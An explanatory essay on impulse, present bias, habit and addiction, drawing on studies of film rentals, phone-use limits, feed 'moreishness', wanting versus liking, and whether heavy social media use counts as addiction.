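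## Impulse: when the moment outweighs a person's own plan

People also act against their own plans while in full control of what they do. Someone decides at lunch to be asleep by eleven, then opens a video app at eleven, aware of the time. If asked then, they would honestly say they wanted to watch, even though their wish at lunch to be asleep by then was just as sincere. Economists explain such reversals mainly by present bias, which gives "impulse" a more exact meaning than it has in everyday speech.

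### A discount on everything except now

In 1937, a year before he proposed revealed preference, Paul Samuelson set out what became the standard way to compare rewards at different times, which is to multiply a reward by a fixed fraction for each period of delay. In 1997 David Laibson added one more number, the present-bias factor β, which shrinks everything that is not happening right now:

value = what happens now + β · (what happens later)

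If β is 1, there is no present bias. (Samuelson's ordinary discounting hardly matters over a day or two, so it is left out here.)

Suppose β is 0.6, and an hour of scrolling on Tuesday night brings 5 units of enjoyment then and takes away 7 on Wednesday through tiredness. On Monday, both the enjoyment and the tiredness are in the future, so β shrinks both. The scrolling is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.6 × 7 = −1.2, and the person plans not to do it. On Tuesday night, the enjoyment is immediate and β shrinks only the tiredness, so the scrolling is worth 5 − 0.6 × 7 = 0.8. The person picks up the phone, even though they have learned nothing new since Monday and their tastes haven't changed.

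An impulse, in this sense, is a want that outweighs a person's plan only because its reward is immediate. This is narrower than a want that comes on suddenly. If the loss from scrolling were 3 the next day, the person would plan to scroll and then do it. If it were 10, they would resist even on Tuesday night. They plan not to scroll and then scroll anyway only when the loss is between 5 and about 8.3, a range that widens as β falls. With chores, the effort comes first and the reward later, so the person plans a run that takes 5 in effort now and brings 7 tomorrow, then skips it.

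Ordinary impatience does not produce these reversals. Suppose someone multiplies by 0.6 for every day of delay. On Tuesday night they also value the scrolling at 0.8, and on Monday they value it at 0.6 × 5 − 0.36 × 7 = 0.48, so they plan to scroll and are content to have done so. Both people leave the same record on Tuesday night, so an observer could tell them apart only by knowing what each had planned.

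People also differ in how well they foresee their own lapses. Economists call someone who expects to give in "sophisticated" and someone who expects to keep to the plan "naive". A sophisticated person may leave the phone in the kitchen overnight, while a naive one keeps making the same resolution to use it less.

### Films for tonight and films for later

Netflix subscribers fit this pattern when they queued highbrow films and then seldom felt like watching them. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had already looked for it in an experiment with real choices, described in *Mixing virtue and vice*. Participants chose from lowbrow films, such as *The Mask*, and highbrow ones, such as *Schindler's List*. Some chose one film at a time, to watch soon afterwards. Others chose all their films at once, so they had longer to wait before watching some of them. Those who chose everything in advance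 picked more highbrow films.

Part of this difference may have nothing to do with time. People who pick several things at once tend to pick a variety, as Read and his co-authors also predicted. Someone who would choose a comedy on each of three separate evenings might include a drama when choosing all three films at once. A second experiment used lottery tickets and again found that people who chose in advance were more willing to wait, picking more tickets for a later prize draw and fewer instant-win ones. Neither kind of ticket makes a person look cultured, so a wish to look cultured can't explain that result, though a taste for variety might.

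Another doubt is that the two kinds of film hardly differ in their downsides for the viewer, as a reader named Hunt Stilwell points out in an email included in the blog post *More on Netflix* (Farrell, 2004). Watching *The Mask* has no unpleasant aftereffects like a hangover. If present bias is at work, it must be because the highbrow film takes more effort now and its benefits come later.

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied this question outside the laboratory in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, using four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. The records covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals. Each customer kept an ordered list of films to receive and could have three discs at home at a time, with no late fees. Customers therefore ranked films in advance but decided on the night which disc to play.

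Volunteers rated 500 of the films in the catalogue on two scales, one for films people felt they should watch and one for films they wanted to watch. The researchers used these ratings to estimate a score for every film in the catalogue from features such as genre and age. The film at the "should" end was *Kokoda Frontline*, a documentary from the Second World War, and the film at the "want" end was *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film.

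Customers kept the "should" films longer, but not by much. The model predicts that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half, or 17%, longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. These two films are near opposite ends of the scale. Milkman and colleagues also looked at pairs of films that a customer had received one after the other. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first film was the more worthy of the two, compared with 11.3% when it was the less worthy. The true gap is probably larger, because in some pairs the second disc arrived after the customer had watched the first.

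The pattern also varies by customer and genre. In an analysis of individual customers, only 55% tended to keep worthier films longer. Foreign films stayed out about 5% longer than other films with similar features, but for documentaries, which had the strongest link to "should" ratings of any genre, the difference was about 1% and could easily be due to chance.

Some customers may have sensibly kept a serious film on hand until they were in the mood for it. Milkman and colleagues argue against this explanation because the gap shrank as customers gained experience, as one would expect if they were learning to correct a mistake. They also surveyed 121 people who remembered watching such a pair out of order. About 65% said the "want" film had been more appealing when the time came, but 31% said they had been saving the other one for when they were in the mood. Neither film study appears to have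 had a direct replication, so present bias is a reasonable but tentative explanation of both.

Dwell time would also have been misleading for some of these discs. They stayed in the customer's home for a long time because the customer kept putting off watching them, and a company could have mistaken that for interest.

### Paying people to use their phones less

The strongest evidence about impulse on phones comes from a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time, and the researchers followed their use of six things that people find especially tempting: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

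For three weeks, a quarter of the participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their earlier use of these apps, up to $150. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. After the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less for three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. The lasting effect suggests habit formation, in which using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow.

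The second treatment, which bears more directly on impulse, gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. New or changed limits took effect the next day, so people had to decide in advance. When time ran out, the app closed, and most participants could not reopen it immediately. Although participants earned nothing by setting limits, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the last weeks of the study. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

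The tool would have had little effect if people had spent only as much time on these apps as they would have chosen the day before. Participants also seemed only partly aware of their problem. The control group kept underestimating how much they would use the apps over the next three weeks, by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use and offered a reward for accurate predictions.

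To estimate how much use comes from self-control problems in the long run, Allcott and colleagues built a model with two main parts. The first is temptation. At the moment of use, each minute has an extra appeal, γ, that the person did not count when planning. This works much like present bias, but it adds weight to the present instead of taking weight from the future. The second is a stock of habit, s, which grows with use, x, and fades over time:

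next period's s = ρ · (this period's s + this period's x)

Here ρ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that habits last longer. Temptation leads to extra use today, which adds to the stock and makes the apps more attractive tomorrow, even without counting tomorrow's temptation. The model implies that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day in the long run. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits removed because today's extra use also increases later use.

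Allcott and colleagues regard this estimate as conservative because it assumes that the limits removed all temptation, when they probably removed only some. That is likely, but a limit also closes the app on an evening when a friend in trouble needs to talk, so the person may have had good reason to want a few of the 22 minutes. The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade.

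In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) show that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of screen time a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A platform that attributed a third of everyone's screen time to self-control problems would therefore be wrong about most of its users. It also couldn't tell which minutes those were, because the experiment measured total use, not the value of particular videos or posts.

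People can also use something too much without being worse off for having it. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year for all American users of social media. Other estimates put Americans' yearly benefit from a single platform at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. The bonus raised participants' overall well-being a little, by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of this came from better concentration, and there was no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

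Some of the numbers may be out of date, because the experiment began in the first months of the pandemic, when people used their phones more, and before short videos spread to nearly every platform. The participants were also not representative of American adults, although the estimated effect of self-control problems grew when the researchers adjusted for this. The surveys asked participants about their ideal screen time and then encouraged them to set limits to match, so a limit that people had to find in their phone's settings would probably have a smaller effect.

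### Paying to be stopped

A time limit of this kind is a commitment device, something people use now to restrict what they can do later. A person who always follows their plans has no use for one, so economists treat demand for commitment as evidence of self-control problems. Participants in the phone experiment were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three weeks. In the Philippines, Nava Ashraf and others offered a bank's former clients a savings account with restricted withdrawals. Milkman and colleagues report that women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed more present bias were more likely to open the account.

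The best-known paper on this subject is no longer usable as evidence. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people did better work when someone else gave them a separate deadline for each task than when they set their own deadlines or had a single one at the end. Many later papers relied on this result, including the study of DVD rentals, which cites it as evidence that people will accept disadvantages to restrain themselves. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated one of the experiments and found that changing the deadlines made almost no difference to any of the three measures of performance.

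*Psychological Science* published the replication in July 2026. In August, Ariely's *An Update* (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the original data and said that the surviving records were not enough to answer the questions about them. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson then reported evidence of fraud in the data in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), on their blog Data Colada. The journal retracted the original paper on September 2, after Wertenbroch requested the retraction in July, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*. The retraction doesn't affect the results of the phone, savings and film studies, which use their own data.

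A more general objection is that people may accept a commitment without having a self-control problem. Mariana Carrera and others showed in 2021 that some people accept such offers to please the experimenter, or because they misjudge what the offer is worth. Misjudgment alone can lead many people to accept. Suppose nobody in a group needs a blocking app, and it is enough of a nuisance to be worth −$1 to each of them. If their estimates of its value have random errors with a standard deviation of $4, about 40% of them will think it worth having. An economist who treated acceptance as evidence of a self-control problem would wrongly conclude that such problems were common in the group.

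Allcott and colleagues reply that this applies less to their experiment. Carrera and others studied a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, while the phone users could change their limits every day for 12 weeks, long enough to notice a mistake. The people who used the limits also scored higher on other measures of self-control problems, a link that was missing in the earlier study.

Their third reason is that another method that does not rely on the limits gave an even larger estimate. The researchers asked participants to choose between the bonus and various sums of cash. Someone who expects to earn $50 from the bonus and has no trouble with self-control should be happy to take $50 in cash instead, because the cash comes without any pressure to put down the phone. But 24% of participants said they valued the bonus more than the cash, because they wanted the extra incentive.

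These replies are persuasive about the experiment as a whole, but not about any one person in it. A platform that saw a user set a time limit could not be sure the user had a problem. It could infer even less from the absence of a limit, since a naive person may have the strongest impulses and see no need for one.

### Sessions that run too long

In the phone experiment, the limits people set showed what they had wanted a day earlier. Most platforms have data only on what users do once they have opened the app. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of how much a well-meaning platform could learn from that behavior.

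In the model, a user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to system 2, the deliberate side of the user, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, system 2 wants to go on with probability q. The part of the session that system 2 wants therefore has an average length of

1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q) items,

and each of these items brings a net gain of v − W.

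System 2 has then had enough, but the user can't necessarily leave. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, the impulsive side, which moves on to the next item before system 2 can object. The unwanted part of the session continues until an item fails to do this, and it has an average length of

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p) items.

These items are worth nothing to system 2, and each one uses up time worth W. Adding the two parts together gives the expected worth of a session, E[S], and its expected length, E[T]:

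E[S] = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

E[T] = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The formulas hold as long as E[S] is positive. If it would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user never opens the app, so both quantities are zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call q the content's "span" and p its "moreishness", a British word for the quality in food that makes someone want more.

Suppose that W = 1 and v = 1.5.

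| Content | q | p | Length of session | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 items | 7 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 items | 0 |

A platform that tested the second and third feeds against the original would see the average session grow from 10 items to 14 in both tests. It would count the two changes as equally successful, although one reduced the value of each visit to the user by four-fifths and the other raised it by two-fifths. Testing more users would make the estimate of session length more precise, but session length alone would still not show which change had helped the user.

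As the platform makes the feed more moreish, sessions grow until p reaches 5/6, when they last 15 items and are worth nothing to the user. Any further increase makes a visit worse than staying away, so the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes, the feed with the longest sessions is worth exactly zero to the user. This would also explain why people who delete their accounts are often heavy users. To the platform, such users look more and more satisfied until the day they go "cold turkey".

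This ending depends on the user being sophisticated, meaning that they know what an average visit is worth. The phone experiment suggests people are somewhat too optimistic. Suppose p is really 0.9, so that the unwanted part lasts 9 items and a visit is worth 5 − 9 = −4. A user who believes p is 0.8 expects a visit to be worth 1 and keeps coming back, so their regular visits are no better evidence of what they want than their long ones.

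Moreishness is not always bad for the user, because content that grips people may also be better. Suppose that raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raises v from 1.5 to 1.7. The session then lasts 11 items and is worth 6, more than the original feed. Session length can also rise misleadingly without any impulse. A series of long tutorials may take 20 items to teach what a shorter series could teach in 10. With p at 0, q at 0.95 and v at 1.2, the session is twice as long as the original but worth only 4.

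Counting how many people visit at all may help separate these cases, since people differ in what else they could be doing. For a user whose time is worth 1.2 per item elsewhere, a visit to the original feed is worth 3, and a visit to the feed that stays interesting for longer is worth 4.2. A visit to the moreish feed would be worth −1.8, so this user stops coming. A change that lengthens sessions but drives some people away is therefore suspicious. The trial on a Chinese video platform tracked next-day return alongside viewing time to detect this kind of difference.

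A platform can also suggest a break, which interrupts system 1 and gives system 2 a chance to end the session. Users who are still interested will mostly carry on, so if many leave at the break, moreishness was probably what kept them on the feed.

In the model, nothing carries over from one session to the next, so it has no counterpart to the habit stock in the phone experiment. It also leaves out the way cues can trigger craving in addiction.

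### Siding with the planner

All these calculations measure value by the planner's preferences. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, system 1 also gets something from each item that appeals to it, but the value of a session doesn't include this. If it did, the four extra items in the moreish feed might be a gain. Similarly, the scrolling on Tuesday night is a mistake only if Monday's weights are the right ones.

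There are decent reasons to side with the planner. The scrolling looks worthwhile only on Tuesday night. The person rejects it on Monday, and on Wednesday, when they are tired, they wish they had kept to the plan. People also act on the planner's view when they can, as the phone users did with their limits. And the planner's calculation on Monday includes all 5 units of pleasure from scrolling.

But the planner can be wrong about the facts. If the tiredness from the hour of scrolling turns out to be 4 and not 7, the scrolling was worth doing and Monday's plan was mistaken. A planner may also forget how tiring Wednesday will be and schedule a three-hour subtitled film. The renters who were saving a serious film for the right mood may have judged their evenings better than they had when they made their lists. Read and his co-authors end by asking whether choosing in advance or choosing one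 at a time comes closer to what people "really" want, but their experiments cannot settle it.

Research on regret offers less support for sticking to a plan than one might expect. *Repenting Hyperopia*, whose title refers to excessive far-sightedness, challenges a common assumption in the literature on self-control, that people who give in to temptation are sorry afterwards. In *When Virtue Is a Vice*, Keinan and Kivetz (2008) report that regret about an indulgence fades sharply with time, while passing up a pleasure can lead to strong regret years later. They also changed what people bought by asking them to imagine their long-term regrets.

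This probably matters more for some pleasures than for others. People may well look back and wish they had taken more holidays, but it is hard to imagine many wishing they had scrolled more. Still, a person has no single far-sighted view. What they plan on Monday, what they think when they wake up tired on Wednesday and what they think ten years later may all differ, and whether calm reflection should override any of these is a philosophical question. A platform that surveys its users also faces a practical problem, because their answers about the same evening may depend on whether it asks them the next morning or the next year.

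## Compulsion, addiction and habit: wanting without liking

Research on addiction raises the possibility that people can feel a strong pull towards something they hardly enjoy. If this happens with apps, a long session of late-night scrolling may not be good evidence that someone enjoyed it, let alone that they planned it.

### Where the boundaries lie

Habits, compulsions and addictions can look alike in a log, because most of what separates them is not in the act itself.

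| | Usual trigger | If the person can't do it | If it stops being rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | A familiar place, time or object | They notice and move on | It continues until they notice or unlearn it |
| Compulsion | A feeling that they have to | They stay uneasy | It continues if it relieves the unease |
| Addiction | Reminders, stress or withdrawal | They crave it and look for another way to get it | It often continues |

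A person who takes out their phone whenever they enter a lift may have a habit or a compulsion. If the battery is flat, someone with a habit puts the phone away and thinks about something else, while someone with a compulsion stays tense until they can look. The psychologist Esther Rincón, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), looks for this discomfort as a sign that a habit has become a need. Slight restlessness is harder to classify, because many people feel it when any routine breaks.

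**Compulsion and addiction.** Someone who checks their bank account thirty times a day for fear of fraud has a compulsion but probably not an addiction, since checking was never a pleasure and treating the fear should end it. An amateur trader who checks share prices as often may have started for the thrill. If the trader now checks mainly to quiet dread, both are doing nearly the same thing for nearly the same reason. The trader could still have an addiction, because *The dark side of emotion* (Koob, 2015) counts distress when access is cut off as part of addiction, along with compulsion and loss of control.

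The psychologist Edwin Guthrie told a visitor that eating an apple was a good way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. Guthrie had always lit a cigarette after eating, and he lit this one out of habit, without any craving, even if he was also addicted to nicotine.

The standard laboratory test doesn't settle such cases. Researchers make a reward less valuable, for example by feeding an animal until it is full, and call the behaviour a habit if the animal keeps working for the reward. But an unusually strong motivation could also keep it working, as Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge point out in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024).

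### How wanting separates from liking

Robinson and Berridge proposed incentive-sensitization theory in 1993. They put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean incentive salience, a cue's pull on attention and action. This pull differs from a considered wish and can occur without the person noticing. Liking is the pleasure of having the wanted thing.

In the 1980s most researchers believed dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. They also knew that repeated doses of some drugs can make the dopamine system more reactive, a change called sensitization that can last for years. If dopamine produced pleasure, people with addictions should have been getting more enjoyment from smaller doses, but nobody thought they were.

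Berridge measured pleasure in rats by their facial expressions. Like human babies, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate, drank or sought any reward of their own accord. But the rats licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths.

Other experiments increased dopamine. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* (Linnet, 2014) describes one in which rats learned to press a lever for a reward and, separately, that a tone accompanied free rewards. The researchers then tested them without rewards, so that enjoyment could not affect the pressing. When the tone sounded, rats with amphetamine injected into the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, pressed more than rats injected with salt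 water. The amphetamine did not change their facial reactions to the taste of sugar.

Rats can even come to want something painful. Researchers stimulated the amygdala, which is connected to the same circuits, whenever a rat came across a rod that gave it mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two touches, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. This proves that "wanting" can exist without liking, though the researchers had to stimulate the brain directly to produce it.

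Evidence from people is less dramatic but supports the same conclusion. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Their behaviour revealed something they couldn't report, as defenders of involuntary signals would expect, but it didn't reveal anything they enjoyed.

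Some drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, such as urges to gamble, shop or binge on food. A few patients take far more of their medication than doctors prescribe, though they don't seem to like it more than other patients do.

From these findings, Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use lastingly sensitizes the dopamine system in vulnerable people. In their account, dopamine drives "wanting" but not liking, so reminders of the drug trigger increasingly strong "wanting" even if the drug is no more enjoyable than before. In a ten-year study, drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking stayed high and stable. "Wanting" that outgrows liking is therefore more typical of addiction than "wanting" with no liking at all.

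Cravings also come in bursts and depend on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, when they know they can't smoke, but start to crave a cigarette as landing approaches.

### Objections to the distinction

Koob wrote in 2015 that there was little independent evidence separating "wanting" from "liking". In Koob's own theory, people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape the misery of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge reply that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and they cite human studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced wanting but not liking. They are reviewing their own theory, so these experiments should count for more than their confidence in it. It is also unclear why some studies find weaker dopamine activity in people with addictions. Robinson and Berridge suggest that this may result from heavy use,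 or from testing people in a laboratory with no drugs in sight.

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, starts from a theory that the same rewards underlie both motivation and emotion, which leaves little room for separate systems for wanting and liking. People are motivated when they anticipate a reward, and feel an emotion when they receive it or miss it. Wanting and liking should therefore rise and fall together as long as a person is acting to get the reward. On this view, what looks like wanting without liking may just be habit, since the two can diverge once an action is so well practised that a stimulus triggers it directly, whatever the reward is now worth.

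Habit explains Guthrie's cigarette well. It is a less convincing explanation for someone who borrows money, crosses a city and finds a new dealer, because that person is solving new problems to reach a goal. The rats also returned to the shock rod after very little practice. Habit probably accounts for some but not all of the behaviour that people attribute to "wanting".

### Mistakes triggered by cues

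Economists have used this research to ask when drug use shows what a person prefers. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) starts from three premises: that use among people with addictions is frequently a mistake, that past use makes people more sensitive to the cues that trigger such mistakes, and that people know this about themselves and try to manage it.

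*From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), a less technical paper, explains the mistake. The brain has a fast, simple mechanism that learns to forecast how rewarding something will be. Suppose the forecast starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the reward signal each time. A snack that gives 10 units of pleasure produces forecasts of 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and eventually 10. Suppose a drug also gives 10 units of pleasure but acts directly on the mechanism, adding 5 to the signal. The forecasts become 7.5, 11.25 and 13.1, and eventually 15. Experience never corrects the error, because the drug adds the same 5 each time.

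Bernheim and Rangel treat the pull of a drug as an exaggerated forecast of how much a person will like it, which lets them call acting on that pull a mistake. Their theory differs slightly from that of Robinson and Berridge, who think that people can "want" a drug without expecting to like it.

In their model, a person is always in one of two modes. In the "cold" mode, they choose what they prefer, which may include the drug. In the "hot" mode, which a cue triggers, they always use the drug, whatever they prefer. The probability of entering the hot mode depends on past use, chance encounters with cues and how the person has chosen to live.

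For example, suppose someone values an evening in a bar at 5 and an evening at home at 3, and a lapse into heavy drinking lowers the evening's value by 10. If there is a 10% chance of a lapse at the bar and none at home, the bar is worth 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 4, so they go. After years of drinking, the chance may rise to 40%. The bar is then worth 1, so they stay at home.

An observer who saw only these choices could wrongly conclude from the drinking at the bar that the person likes to drink heavily, when in the hot mode they would have drunk regardless of their preferences. The observer could also mistake staying at home for a loss of interest in bars, though the person likes them as much as ever. Similarly, someone who deletes an app may have enjoyed it but been unable to use it in moderation.

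Bernheim and Rangel argue that a person has one set of preferences across both modes, and that the hot mode fails to serve it. By contrast, in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, system 1 gets something of its own from each chip. Bernheim and Rangel's main evidence is that people often describe their drug use as a mistake, sometimes while they are using. People also check themselves into locked clinics or take drugs that make alcohol sickening. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day to try, but only 4.7% managed more than three months.

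The difference affects which policies would help. Under present bias, a tax on cigarettes can correct for smokers giving too little weight to the future. In the hot mode, people use the drug at any price, so a tax may only make them poorer. Bernheim and Rangel see more promise in removing cues, for example by limiting advertising.

### Addiction as choice

Other researchers doubt that such use is a mistake. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) model people who know that using a drug today will make them want it more later, and take this into account. Past use builds up a stock, like the stock of habit in *Digital Addiction*. A larger stock makes a person's life worse but increases the benefit of the next dose.

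Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day's drinking brings 4 + S units of benefit, where S is the stock built up by past drinking, and that this stock does 3S units of harm a day whether or not the person drinks. When S is 4, a day of drinking is worth 8 − 12 = −4, and a day without it is worth −12. The drinker is worse off than someone who never started, whose day is worth 0, but still gains 8 by drinking today. If they foresaw all this and started anyway, their drinking shows what they preferred, and an observer has no reason to discount it.

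The theory implies that people will cut down before an expected price rise, and there is evidence that smokers do. But this doesn't rule out cue-triggered mistakes, because the people in Bernheim and Rangel's model also plan ahead in the cold mode. Becker and Murphy have more difficulty explaining why people use commitment devices such as the locked clinics.

A second group of critics accepts that addiction is harmful and often irrational but denies that it is involuntary. Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy note in *Alternative Models of Addiction* that twentieth-century theories tended to treat addiction either as a moral failure or as a brain disease. The psychologist Gene Heyman, in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), argues that people with addictions weigh each dose on its own, and would choose differently if they compared whole ways of living. The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that people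 often keep using drugs for a purpose, such as relief from suffering, when they have few better options.

Both cite contingency management, a treatment that rewards people for proof that they have not used a drug. In a 1994 trial by Stephen Higgins and others, 40 people dependent on cocaine received the same counselling for 24 weeks. For the first half of the trial, one group also earned vouchers for each cocaine-free urine sample. In that group, 75% completed treatment and the longest period of abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks, compared with 40% and 6 weeks in the other group. Vouchers would not stop a tic or a seizure, so cocaine use must be at least partly under voluntary control.

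Robinson and Berridge accept this but think that addiction can still be compulsive in another sense. People with addictions are more like a starving person than like Aristotle's example of compulsion, a person carried off by the wind who contributes nothing to what happens. A starving person can refuse food at a given moment but finds it harder and harder to think about anything else. People with addictions also have to resist again and again. Someone who resists 95% of temptations has only about an 8% chance of getting through 50 of them without a lapse.

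Both sides can also explain why American soldiers addicted to heroin in Vietnam relapsed much less often than other young men with addictions. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the veterans encountered fewer cues at home. A choice theorist can answer that they had more to lose at home, and both explanations may be right.

The dispute matters less than it might seem for inferring what people want from their behaviour. If Heyman is right, people choose every dose but would still reject the overall pattern those choices produce. Only Becker and Murphy's theory gives an observer grounds to treat heavy use as evidence that a person wants that pattern.

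### Eyes drawn to drug cues

If drug cues draw people's attention, gaze and response times might show who is affected. In a common test, the visual probe task, two pictures appear side by side, one related to a drug. A dot then replaces one of the pictures, and participants press a key as soon as they see it. Those who respond faster when the dot replaces the drug picture were probably already looking there. In a version of the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in, and drug words slow them down. This attentional bias resembles the way colours that once earned people money continue to distract them.

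Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which heroin users with a stronger attentional bias were more likely to relapse within three months. This bias is only weakly linked to craving, however. Matt Field, Marcus Munafò and Ingmar Franken pooled 68 sets of data in 2009 and found an average correlation of 0.19. The correlation was 0.36 for direct measures of attention, such as eye movements, and 0.18 for indirect ones, such as response times.

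These correlations are too weak to predict any one person's craving well. Suppose someone used a drug user's attentional bias to guess their craving, guessing above the median if the bias was above the median and below it otherwise. If both measures follow a bell curve, the guess would be right 56% of the time with a correlation of 0.19 and 62% of the time with a correlation of 0.36.

Part of the problem is that the common tests are unreliable. In 2012 Alia Ataya and others found that the visual probe task had very poor internal reliability among people who used drugs or alcohol, although the Stroop task did better. If a test has a reliability of 0.2, only a fifth of the variation in its scores reflects lasting differences between people. When someone scores two standard deviations above average on such a test, the best estimate of their true score is only 0.4 standard deviations above average.

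Unreliable tests also make a link look weaker than it is. If the bias test has a reliability of 0.2 and the craving questionnaire 0.8, a measured correlation of 0.19 would imply a true correlation of almost 0.5. Attention and craving may therefore be closely connected, but a platform still couldn't learn much about a particular user from a few glances.

The Stroop task shows another way to misread hesitation. In the drift-diffusion model, a slow response means that the options are close in value. But when a smoker is slow to name the colour of the word "cigarette", it is because the word has drawn their attention away from the task, not because they are undecided between red and blue. Someone who feels a stronger pull may be slower still.

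### Gambling and the near-miss

Gambling is a useful test because no drug enters the body. Linnet reviews small brain-imaging studies and concludes that people with gambling disorder respond more strongly than others to the prospect of winning, but less strongly to winning itself. These two results come from different experiments. One compared 15 people with the disorder to 16 without it and found that the first group responded more strongly to expected gains, but no differently once the outcome was known. Another compared 12 people with the disorder to 12 without it and found that the first group responded less strongly to wins.

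Linnet reads this as more "wanting" and less "liking", but the decrease in "liking" doesn't follow. If dopamine does not produce pleasure, as Robinson and Berridge argue, a weaker response in a dopamine-rich region can't show that gamblers enjoy winning less.

Near-misses separate wanting from liking more directly, because researchers can ask players about both. In 2009 Luke Clark and others had volunteers play a simple slot machine and rate each outcome. When the reel stopped one place from a win, players found it less pleasant than a clear loss but said they wanted to play more. This happened only when they had chosen the winning symbol themselves.

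A near-miss in a game of pure chance gives no information about the next spin, so the stronger urge to play that follows it has no basis in the odds. That urge may not always lead to more gambling. In 2020, Jeffrey Pisklak and others reviewed half a century of research, ran new experiments, and found little support for the idea that near-misses keep people playing.

Uncertainty itself may strengthen wanting. Rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by a reward half the time than to one that always is. In monkeys waiting for a possible reward, dopamine activity was highest when the chance of getting it was 50% and lowest when it was 0% or 100%. Feeds are also unpredictable, since the next post may be wonderful or dull. They may plausibly have a similar effect, but these experiments do not show that they do.

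### Whether heavy social media use is an addiction

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, lists social media addiction as a disorder. Estimates of how common it is vary widely. In *Hooked on virtual social life* (2021), 5% of participants scored above the cut-off on the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, a questionnaire based on ideas about drug addiction. *Physical activity and social media addiction* (2026) cites a pooled estimate of 18.4% for university students.

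Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports on a survey of 380 American Instagram users by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood. In the survey, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. That 2% is about eight people, so the true share could easily be 1% or 4%. Anderson and Wood conclude that most excessive use is habit.

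They suspect that the news media encourage people to call their social media use an addiction. They found 4,383 American articles from a three-year period with the phrase "social media addiction" and only 50 with "social media habit". The count shows which phrase journalists prefer, but not that it influenced readers. The label may also do harm. In an experiment with 824 other users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the app more.

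Clinicians have reservations. Natalia Martín-María, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the people surveyed averaged 44 years old, and wants the study repeated with people aged 12 to 30. Rincón says clinics do see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school, though people rarely come in about Instagram alone. Moretta and Wegmann go further and propose diagnostic criteria in *Toward the classification of social media use disorder*.

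Wadsley and Ihssen, in *The psychophysiology of Instagram*, found signs of pleasant arousal when people used Instagram for short periods, and signs of unpleasant arousal when they stopped. The unpleasant arousal could be mild withdrawal, or just annoyance at the interruption.

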